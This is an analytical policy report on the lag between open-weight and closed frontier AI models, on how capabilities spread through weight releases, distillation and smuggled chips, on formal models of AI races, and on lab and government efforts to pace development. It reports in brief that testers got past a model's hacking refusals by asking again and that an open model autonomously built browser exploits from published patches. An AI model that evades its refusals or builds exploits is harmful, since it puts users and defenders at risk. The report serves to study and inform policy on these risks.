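Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models in general capability by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it counted back to the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. This standard is generous to open-weight models, because one counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in as few as 5% of statistical resamplings of the scores. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

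*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models on AISI's own hacking tests. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the 32-step simulated network attack described in the previous section, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it has few such simulations. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of Epoch AI's index built from cyber benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Some of those scores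 rest on only a few tests.

The newest figures concern Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public on 4 November. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used another general index and found that the first public closed model with the same score was Claude Fable 5.1. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it matched Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the old ones. Neither model finished AISI's hardest simulation.

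| Measured by | Capability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May | General | Best on each day | 4 months (6 by the stricter test) |
| AISI, July | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| AISI, December | Cyber | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months at release |

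Raschka's two numbers for one model show that the results differ because the lag depends on when it is measured. It is shortest on the day an open-weight model comes out and grows by a day every day until the next one. AISI compares release dates. Epoch AI averages over all days, including the long waits between releases, and Lee and Barry measured GLM-5.3 when it had been public for about a month. The lag at release is the number to use when planning a defence, because an attacker can download the model that day.

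These figures show no clear trend. The cyber lag has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured through most of 2025, and AISI's December results suggest that it has since roughly held steady. The general lag measured by Epoch AI has risen slightly from its average of three months between 2023 and October 2025.

Benchmarks probably overstate the abilities of open-weight models somewhat. Epoch AI notes that these models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI gave six models realistic tasks from its own office, the open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined ones. NIST, the US standards agency, found a much bigger gap than general scores would suggest when it tested whether Kimi K3, Moonshot's summer model, could take complete control of a target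 program. Kimi K3 succeeded in 0 of 41 attempts, against an average of 20 of 41 for the most capable models. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining difference more to reliability over long operations than to knowledge of hacking.

Each of these lags also starts from a public or semi-public release. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for weeks before they announced it, and the leading labs now hold models that outsiders haven't seen. The full time between a capability first appearing and becoming available in a downloadable model is therefore longer than the table suggests. That extra time helps defenders only if the developer tells them what is coming or lets them use the model.

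The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so an ordinary misuser has to wait a little longer for a model they can run. Somala and Emberson found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year (listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page).

### The routes by which capabilities spread

Most of the measured lags end when one company decides to publish its model's weights, which means giving up monitoring and account bans. Training the model to refuse is almost the only safeguard that remains, and AISI notes that people can often undo it easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusal by asking again, without having to undo the training.

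Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the material it used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept the general coding skills, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The model still matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. The removal may have had some effect, since the model might have done better with the missing data. But an agent that can write code, run tools and persist through a long task seems to have most of the skills a competent hacker needs. Moonshot had promised only not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and a model five months behind does not extend it.

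The US government could forbid American companies to release model weights, but as of December that would not affect the best downloadable model, which is Chinese. On Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, is about three months behind China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Chinese government has more influence over the spread of these models. In October it proposed to ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and to restrict exports of AI tools that look for vulnerabilities. If publishing weights counts as exporting, those rules could do more to slow the spread of hacking tools than anything the United States can do alone.

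A second route is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A follower can do this by paying for access to a closed model and collecting its answers to a very large number of questions. The Next Web reported that on 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial" scale. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

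Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. An unnamed US official told Reuters in November that the US government considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of using the best outputs of Claude Fable to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this would explain why Kimi K3 is strong in general but weak at hacking. This is plausible because Fable passes hacking requests to an older model, so training on Fable's outputs would do little to improve another model's hacking ability.

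Harvested outputs from Fable are a partial explanation at best, because Moonshot had announced that it would release Kimi K3's weights at the end of July, less than two months after Fable came out. Fable's answers could have influenced only a late stage of training. By autumn Moonshot also had a model that was good at hacking. With so few developers to coordinate, catching customers who harvest outputs is realistic. Doing so could lengthen the lag a good deal if the US official is right, but perhaps by only a few weeks if the people close to the Chinese companies are right.

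Smuggled chips let followers train their own models. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which US export controls cover, and the estimated 450,000 smuggled chips would be enough for many companies. Others can build models without American chips. Export controls slow this at first, but they also guarantee a Chinese chip maker such as Huawei a large home market, because its customers can't rely on Nvidia. Once separate supply chains can make enough chips of adequate quality, the original chokepoint gives Washington little influence over what they produce.

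A large advantage in AI chips has so far given the United States only a modest lead over China. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If capability depended only on compute and shared algorithms, a sevenfold shortage of compute would put a follower about thirteen months behind, the time a sixfold yearly gain takes to make up a factor of seven. On most tests, the measured lag is less than half that. Distillation, rented computers abroad, smuggled chips and good Chinese research could all account for the difference, but nobody has measured their separate effects. The lag might be even shorter without the controls, so this doesn't show that they have failed.

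### What a few months are worth

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that governments should use this time to prepare for everyone having the capability, instead of trying to delay its spread indefinitely. Part of the reason is that indefinite denial would require a government to watch more people as the number of chips needed falls, from a few companies when a dangerous model takes 20,000 chips to everyone who owns a rack of servers when it takes 93.

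Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who are sceptical of most claims about AI catastrophe, argued in 2026 that nonproliferation is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. One leak, one theft or one company publishing its weights is enough to defeat it, and a society that relied on the policy has no other defence. They prefer resilience, which means having many separate defences that work no matter who has the capability. Their earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) uses phishing as an example. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't detect whether the email is fraudulent, but a mail filter, a browser warning and a well-designed operating system can each stop the attack later.

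Defenders of restriction have two replies. The first is that a few months is enough time to repair a lot of software. With early access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla could repair Firefox while few attackers had anything comparable. The second is that resilience is slow to build, because it depends on work by thousands of hospitals, water companies and volunteer programmers, many of whom have no budget for it. Giving up restrictions before those defences exist would expose people for years.

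The value of the delay depends on how quickly the owners of vulnerable systems repair them. If they repair half of the remaining systems every h months, a fraction 2^(−L/h) is still vulnerable after a head start of L months. With a six-month head start, one system in eight is still vulnerable when attackers get the capability if h is two months, and 84% are if h is two years. These values of h are invented, but real systems differ at least this much. A browser updates itself within days, while a factory controller may run the same software for a decade.

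Some dangers don't come from a flaw that defenders can repair. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. They recommend that governments intervene early in the spread of capabilities that favour attackers this heavily. Defenders can stockpile protective equipment and set up checks on DNA orders in advance, but six months is a short time to do so. None of the lags in the table measures the ability to make biological weapons, so it isn't known how long defenders would have to prepare.

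The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Toner's buffer exists partly because developers and governments restrict access, so anyone who wants to use it has a reason to want some restriction. Kapoor and Narayanan's objection is strongest against a government that restricts access and does nothing else. The two sides disagree mainly about money and intrusion, such as whether another month of delay justifies more surveillance, less competition and less open research.

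### October 2026

Events in October 2026 tested both positions. On 21 October the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web. News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would break into websites before the sites installed the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK had found no reports of mass exploitation.

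Supporters of restriction can say that defenders had better tools and found the flaws first. That is true as far as anyone knows, but there is no evidence in this case that attackers had tried the same audit and lacked a good enough model. Once word got out, the lead had shrunk from months to days. Websites then depended on maintainers who could produce a fix quickly and organisations willing to take their own sites partly offline, both of which advocates of resilience recommend. Five days without mass attacks is also a short record, since many owners of small websites update late or never.

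Developers often publish a fix before it reaches users, and an attacker can work out the flaw from the changed code. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 published fixes for Firefox in a test environment cut off from the internet. Without human help, the model built working attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each. The attacks let an attacker read files on a user's computer if the user visited a web page. The same approach failed against Chrome. Exploiting the delay between a fix's publication and its installation used to take considerable skill and time, but can now be done with a free model and a modest budget. Finding more flaws during a head start therefore does limited good unless fixes also reach users faster, and it may even do harm if many published fixes remain uninstalled.

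Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds and champions open models, had argued earlier that autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview's weights in April. GLM-5.3 had reached about the same level, its weights had been public for over a month, and little seemed to have changed. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits that claim after the PHP flaws and a run of others. Lambert largely stands by it but is "nervous about it", and is no longer sure that "fine" describes what is coming, an expensive and forced change in how the industry handles software, though the word still fits for people who, like Lambert, already expected a difficult period. In Lambert's view, a working exploit is still only one step in an attack. The Firefox exploit, for instance, works only if a victim visits a page that the attacker has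 set up.

Lambert is right that the worst predictions of the spring had not come true by the end of October. But the calm after GLM-5.3's release is weak evidence of what an open release in April would have done. GLM-5.3 came out about five months later, after Anthropic's partners and many others had spent the summer repairing the flaws that the stronger models could find. An open release in April would have come before any of those repairs. GLM-5.3 is also a little weaker than Mythos Preview, scoring 160 against 165 on Epoch AI's cyber index. The quiet autumn is equally consistent with these capabilities being less dangerous than people feared and with the head start having worked.

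One way to tell the two apart is to look at software that nobody repaired over the summer. Bogaart and colleagues mention that fixes arrive late for router firmware and phone operating systems. If attackers with open-weight models don't attack these through 2027, Lambert's first opinion will look more plausible. If they do, the head start mainly protected software whose makers were already quick to update it.

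## Do fewer developers race less?

A head start protects people only if the developer that has one uses it to work on safety, and a developer that expects rivals to catch up within months may feel unable to. In most formal models of such races, fewer competitors means less danger, but two rivals can still race hard enough to cause a disaster. Having few developers helps mainly because a government can bind all of them with one rule. By December 2026 no government had adopted a rule about the speed of AI development.

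### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which economists were still citing in 2026, presents a simple model in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

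A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose every team has chosen the same safety level s, and one of them considers lowering it by a small amount ε. The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to the team than losing to a rival, since the AI works with probability s either way and the team loses e when the AI belongs to someone else. The expected gain is therefore εse/µ. The cost is a more dangerous AI if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n, so the expected cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when gain and cost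 are equal, which gives

s = µ/(en),

or s = 1 if µ is at least en. The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero in the second case.

More teams make the race more dangerous because each team has less to lose by cutting corners. A given cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many teams are racing, but the team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, which is less likely in a crowded race. With e = 1 and µ = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, giving a 50% chance of disaster, while five teams each choose 0.2, giving an 80% chance.

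| Teams | Capabilities unknown, e = 1 | Capabilities unknown, e = 0.5 | Capabilities known, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% | 91% |

(All rows assume µ = 1.)

When capabilities are unknown, the danger depends on the number of teams multiplied by the enmity between them, so halving the enmity helps as much as halving the number of teams. Five teams with half the enmity are safer than three with full enmity. A government that removed two competitors could make the race more dangerous if it left the others more hostile to each other.

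The last column shows why Armstrong and colleagues found that information can be harmful. A team that knows it is weak gives up safety to compensate. If the teams also know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses only as much safety as its lead allows, which is s = Δ/e, where Δ is the gap between the top two teams. A leader that is 0.2 ahead at full enmity chooses a safety level of 0.2. (At e = µ = 1, the risk is the same whether teams know only their own capability or everyone's.) Frontier labs are probably closest to the case in this column, since public benchmarks show roughly who is ahead.

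Extra teams can lower the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats many rivals. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3.0% for two teams and 1.3% for five. This exception matters little in practice because it appears only where the risk is already low.

These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured µ or e for a real lab and the model leaves out a lot. In the model, teams choose their safety level once, so they can't watch a rival and respond, reach an agreement, or punish whoever breaks it. It has no regulator, no customers who prefer a safer product, and no danger from losing teams' systems. Teams also care only about their own payoffs, so harm to everybody else doesn't make them more careful.

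### Why two rivals can still race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a game with the smallest possible number of competitors. Two players each choose to develop safely or unsafely. If both choose safety, each expects 59 points. A safe player facing an unsafe one expects 5.4. An unsafe player expects 121.6 against a safe rival and 68 against an unsafe one, multiplied by the probability of avoiding a disaster. These are the expected points at two levels of disaster risk:

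| Own choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe, 30% risk | 85.1 | 47.6 |
| Unsafe, 60% risk | 48.6 | 27.2 |

At 30% risk, each player does better by being unsafe whatever the other does, yet both end up with 47.6 when both being safe would give each 59. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promising to be safe doesn't solve it, because each player would gain by breaking the promise. At 60% risk, each player prefers to be safe if it trusts the other to be safe, and unsafe otherwise. This is a trust dilemma, and reliable information about the other player can be enough for both to choose safety. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma at a risk of about 51.5%. Above about 92%, mutual safety is the only equilibrium.

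In this game, a disaster harms only the player who took the risk. If it ruined both players, playing safe against an unsafe rival would be worth less than 5.4, and both playing unsafe would remain an equilibrium unless disaster were certain. A shared catastrophe therefore doesn't automatically make rivals careful, because a player who expects the other to cause one anyway gains little by playing safe.

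Real companies can change speed as they go. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can do this while safety research advances at a fixed rate g, a fraction of the maximum development speed. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Racing means developing at full speed forever. Pacing means the leader eventually pauses until safety or its rival catches up. If the risk is low, firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. In between, firms may race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.

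The paper's payoffs also imply that mutual pacing is worth more to two firms than mutual racing only if the disaster rate exceeds the extra profit growth that racing gives them. Both firms' profits grow at a rate of α − β when they race side by side and at only g(α − β) when they keep pace with safety, so the extra growth is (1 − g)(α − β). If profits would grow by 10% a year in a race and safety advances at half the maximum speed, the threshold is 5% a year. Two firms that trusted each other completely would still prefer to race if the chance of disaster were 4% a year. Because firms count only their own lost profits, agreement among developers can stop them from racing faster than they want to but may still leave them going faster than the public would choose.

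Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that breaks an understanding can build a longer lead before its rival notices. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes races more dangerous, since teams in their model can use information only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can also use it to respond to cheating. Publishing a ranking of labs' capabilities could therefore make a race more dangerous, while telling competitors that everyone is observing a limit could make it safer.

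*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the effect of a common limit. In its model, three labs divide their compute between customers, safety and capability research from the time AI automates machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common research share that maximises their joint payoff, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%.

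The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are not evidence that racing is this dangerous. The model adds an explanation of why labs race. At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. If labs were driven only by impatience and the ability to pass much of the risk on to others, they would refuse a month's delay only if it lowered the hazard by less than 0.0075. In the model, the contest for commercial leadership accounts for the rest of their reluctance to delay. Gan set the strength of this contest to whatever value made labs race at the assumed speed, rather than estimating it separately.

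A limit strict enough to achieve all this would be close to a pause on capability research. The labs' total compute doubles every six months, so halving the share used for capability research extends the period only from 18 to 22 months. By Gan's formula, the labs would have to cut that share to about 0.06% of their compute to reach 69 months.

In Gan's model, adding labs makes each one race harder if the total hazard stays the same, because each lab then bears a smaller share of it. If each new lab adds its own hazard, individual labs may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. When one lab adopts the coordinated pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way to it. Full openness would work better, because if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and the race would end. But labs publish late and selectively, and full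 publication would also remove the delay that keeps dangerous capabilities from criminals.

A common limit is easier to agree on and check when there are few developers. Three companies make three pairs that have to trust each other, and ten make 45. But having fewer signatories doesn't weaken the incentive to break the agreement. With only two or three serious competitors, a lab that cheats successfully may gain the whole lead.

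### When the rivals are states

A state may care more than a company does about staying ahead. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work), expresses a state's security as

U_i = m_i − ψm_j,

where m_i is its own AI capability, m_j is its rival's, and ψ is a positive number for the strength of the rivalry. If safety work slows capability, a state that does more of it than its rival loses security, so both do the minimum. The conclusion follows quickly because the formula contains no disaster. The paper treats defeat by a rival as an immediate threat and misalignment as a later one.

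*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a state can't ignore the risk of disaster so easily. It responds to people who want the United States to race to superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all mental tasks. Their case assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. The paper accepts both assumptions and argues that they make the race self-defeating.

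If China's government believed that an American project would soon make its nuclear deterrent useless, it would have a reason to attack the project's data centres before the project finished. Washington could avoid this only if Beijing didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about the project, or believed it could win the race. But the argument for racing depends on Beijing understanding the stakes, and the data centres would probably be too large to hide. Beijing would believe it could win only if the race were close, in which case the United States might lose.

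Winning the race would also be dangerous, because a system strong enough to defeat a great power's army could destroy the state that built it if that state lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman argue that only a very rapid jump in capability would give a decisive advantage, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. They add that control is most likely to fail during such a jump. Even a state that kept control would have to deal with the concentration of power at home. They conclude that superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race.

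The argument is strong against anyone who holds both assumptions. It is weaker against a government that expects AI to bring large but gradual economic and military gains, and governments have behaved more like this. Katzke and Futerman also expect that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, because the project would stand apart from the rest of the economy. That expectation looks less plausible in 2026 than it did in 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI sell their strongest public models to businesses and use AI to help build the next ones, so a dangerous project might look much like an ordinary product team.

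In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would hold back from seeking AI dominance on their own because they would expect rivals to sabotage the attempt. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals could begin with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres.

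Concentration makes such threats more credible, since a few very large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. But deterrence also requires each side to know when the other has gone too far. Governments can count the missiles needed to destroy a country, but they can't count improvements to training algorithms, which may matter more than another data centre. A government could start a war by mistaking a harmless project for a bid for dominance, or act too late by waiting for certainty. The threat may prevent an open, all-out race, but it gives little guidance on ordinary commercial competition that speeds up every year.

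### One Western project instead of several

If having fewer competitors reduces racing, having only one might reduce it further. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines merging the leading Western projects with the government closely involved.

A merger would reduce racing within the West, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside a single project can still compete, and regulation could slow separate companies without merging them. The merged project would also lose the benefits of competition. Rival companies examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look more responsible, and build safer products if customers want and can recognise them.

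Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this kind of competition a race to the top. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) attributes it partly to recruitment. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This is plausible for practices outsiders can see, but it should work much less well for internal precautions, such as delaying a company's own use of a new model, which customers and job applicants can't easily judge. Amodei also concedes that although a leading company has more influence over the others, it speeds up the whole field.

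It is unclear how a single American project would affect the race with China. Combining Western computing power could lengthen the American lead, which would give the US room to slow down later. But China might respond by merging its own projects, or try to obstruct the American one, for example by blockading Taiwan. The American project might also be slow and bureaucratic, and if politicians had justified it as the way to beat China, it would be hard to pause when a pause mattered most.

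According to Forethought, a single project would have fewer separate systems to defend and could use the government's best security. But it would also be a more valuable target, and if it grew large enough, it might have more buildings and employees to protect than the separate companies had. Fewer groups could probably steal the weights, but China, with the most resources and a stronger motive, might still succeed. A merger may therefore do more to keep weights from criminals than to prolong the American lead. Governments could get part of the same benefit by requiring several companies to have strong security.

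Overall, Forethought thinks nobody should be confident about centralising. It tentatively thinks a merger would do more harm than good, mostly because of the power one project would hold.

### What the companies have promised

The leading labs publish frameworks describing the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. Some of these frameworks make a lab's precautions depend on what its competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

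Under a clause like this, the number of competitors matters directly. Suppose each rival independently has a 10% chance per year (an invented figure) of releasing such a system. The chance that at least one does so in a year is 19% with two rivals and 61% with nine, though real rivals influence each other. The clause is partly reasonable because a safeguard on one model protects fewer people once an equally dangerous model is available without it. But a second unguarded model could still add risk, especially if the first is harder to use or the risk is misalignment.

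Anthropic moved in a similar direction when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to stop training if it couldn't provide adequate safeguards. The revised policy no longer promises this unconditionally, and it separates what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, which is the problem of unilateral restraint in Gan's model.

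In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. By late September, the letter had more than 1,300 signatories, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: independent evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones, but that an extra year or two could be very useful now. According to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind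 publicly agreed within a day. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies chips to many of the competitors, had publicly opposed a slowdown two days earlier.

This is roughly what we would expect from the models of rivalry. Each company would like the others to slow down and says it would join them, but none has to act until a common limit exists. Their agreement still matters, because it makes a later claim that pacing is pointless harder to defend.

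Critics suspect that calls to slow down are self-interested. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture", according to Axios. He meant that companies shape regulation to serve themselves, usually by making it too expensive for newcomers to compete. Limiting the pace of development could keep the leading developers in their current order, which would benefit the leader most. But a self-serving rule can still slow a race, so it is more useful to ask who has to comply. A licence that every start-up needs would protect incumbents, whereas a rule that applies only to the biggest developers leaves small competitors alone. Karpf also thinks unrestrained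 competition is dangerous and objects mainly to letting the industry regulate itself.

### What the companies have changed

On 29 September 2026, Nvidia and five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page document with four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only a start, while Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety.

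The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so Gan predicts that it will not slow the race. OpenAI announced a large set of more autonomous products on the day it signed. Audits could still make labs more careful at a given speed. But even if every lab in the model had to spend a quarter of its compute on safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 53.6%, a much smaller drop than under the common limit.

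Anthropic has gone further and changed its conduct unilaterally. By the end of November it had begun working with embedded evaluators, and it adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help improve the next one. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that it also postponed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. That is a noticeable sacrifice when rivals are only months behind. The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone, which fits the idea that a company will accept more restraint if its competitors must do the same.

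Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. This is weak evidence, but investors evidently didn't see a short delay as a disaster for the company. It would be stronger evidence if a competitor now postponed one of its own training runs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that OpenAI also wants to pace, and criticizes Amodei for asserting without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. That assumption matters because Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he believes developers can build AI safely.

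### Verification and competition law

A company that slows down needs to know whether its rivals have slowed down too. Power use and chip purchases show how much computing a lab can do, but not how much of it goes to capability research. An experiment to make a model more reliable may look almost the same as one to make it more capable. A lab could also slow its releases while still making fast progress internally. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of hidden lead makes pacing fragile.

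Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, who would have about the same access as employees and would check whether the company keeps its commitments. There is a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Having few developers makes this kind of oversight much easier, since half a dozen frontier labs would need only half a dozen teams. The evaluators would still depend on the company to show them everything, unless a law gave them a right to see it. Checking compliance is harder between rival states, because an inspector who can confirm that a lab is observing a limit may also learn how its best models work.

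The other obstacle is competition law. American law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, because cartels raise prices that way. Several labs that jointly promised to delay their next models could look like a cartel, even if they had good reasons. A company is usually free to slow down on its own and hope that others follow, but its rivals would have made no commitment and would have much to gain by carrying on. Amodei describes some forms of coordination as "legally challenging" and says they need government support. If a government set the limit itself, companies would be obeying a law and would not have to defend a private agreement. The government could also consider the public's potential losses when deciding how fast is safe, which companies have little reason to do.

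### Washington and Beijing

A rule that binds American labs doesn't cover Chinese ones. According to Parekh, neither Washington nor Beijing took up the September proposal, and a Chinese official would have reason to distrust it. Amodei wants to coordinate with China while keeping the chip controls that hold it back. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he presents pacing as a way to gain time without giving up the American lead. The Chinese government may take this as a request to stay behind. Loosening the controls might make China more willing to cooperate, but it would also shorten the lead that makes it easier for American labs to slow down.

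The two governments have nonetheless begun to talk. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. In November, Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and in China's account the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

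The value of an unwritten commitment depends on which dilemma the two governments face. In a trust dilemma, it can help each side believe that the other would accept restraint, and an incident channel can keep an accident from looking like an attack. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would break the commitment as soon as it benefited from doing so. The November statements concern who controls AI and who makes military decisions, so both governments could honour them fully and still develop AI as fast as they can.

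## Does control over developers make AI systems aligned?

A government that controls the leading developers can require all of them to use the alignment methods researchers already have, but it can't produce better methods by ordering them. The methods available in 2026 improve how models behave, but the improvement often doesn't carry over to new models or unfamiliar situations. The government can also delay stronger systems while researchers learn more, though how much the delay helps depends on what people do with the time.

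### Paying the alignment tax and reducing it

The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. LessWrong's reference entry *Alignment tax* describes two extremes. If the tax is zero, an aligned system performs just as well and nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. If aligning a system would eliminate all of its performance, developers have to choose between an unaligned system and none. According to the entry, the actual tax is probably somewhere in between.

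Researchers can try to reduce the alignment tax, or someone can get developers to accept it. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* credits this distinction to Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training models from human feedback. Reducing the tax is technical work, such as improving the algorithms that are easiest to align. Getting developers to accept it means persuading them one at a time, or coordinating them so that none is put at a disadvantage. In *Current work in AI alignment*, Christiano (2020) also separates whether a system is trying to do what people want from whether it is competent. Competence may well improve as AI does, but Christiano expects that getting systems to try to do what people want will remain a problem.

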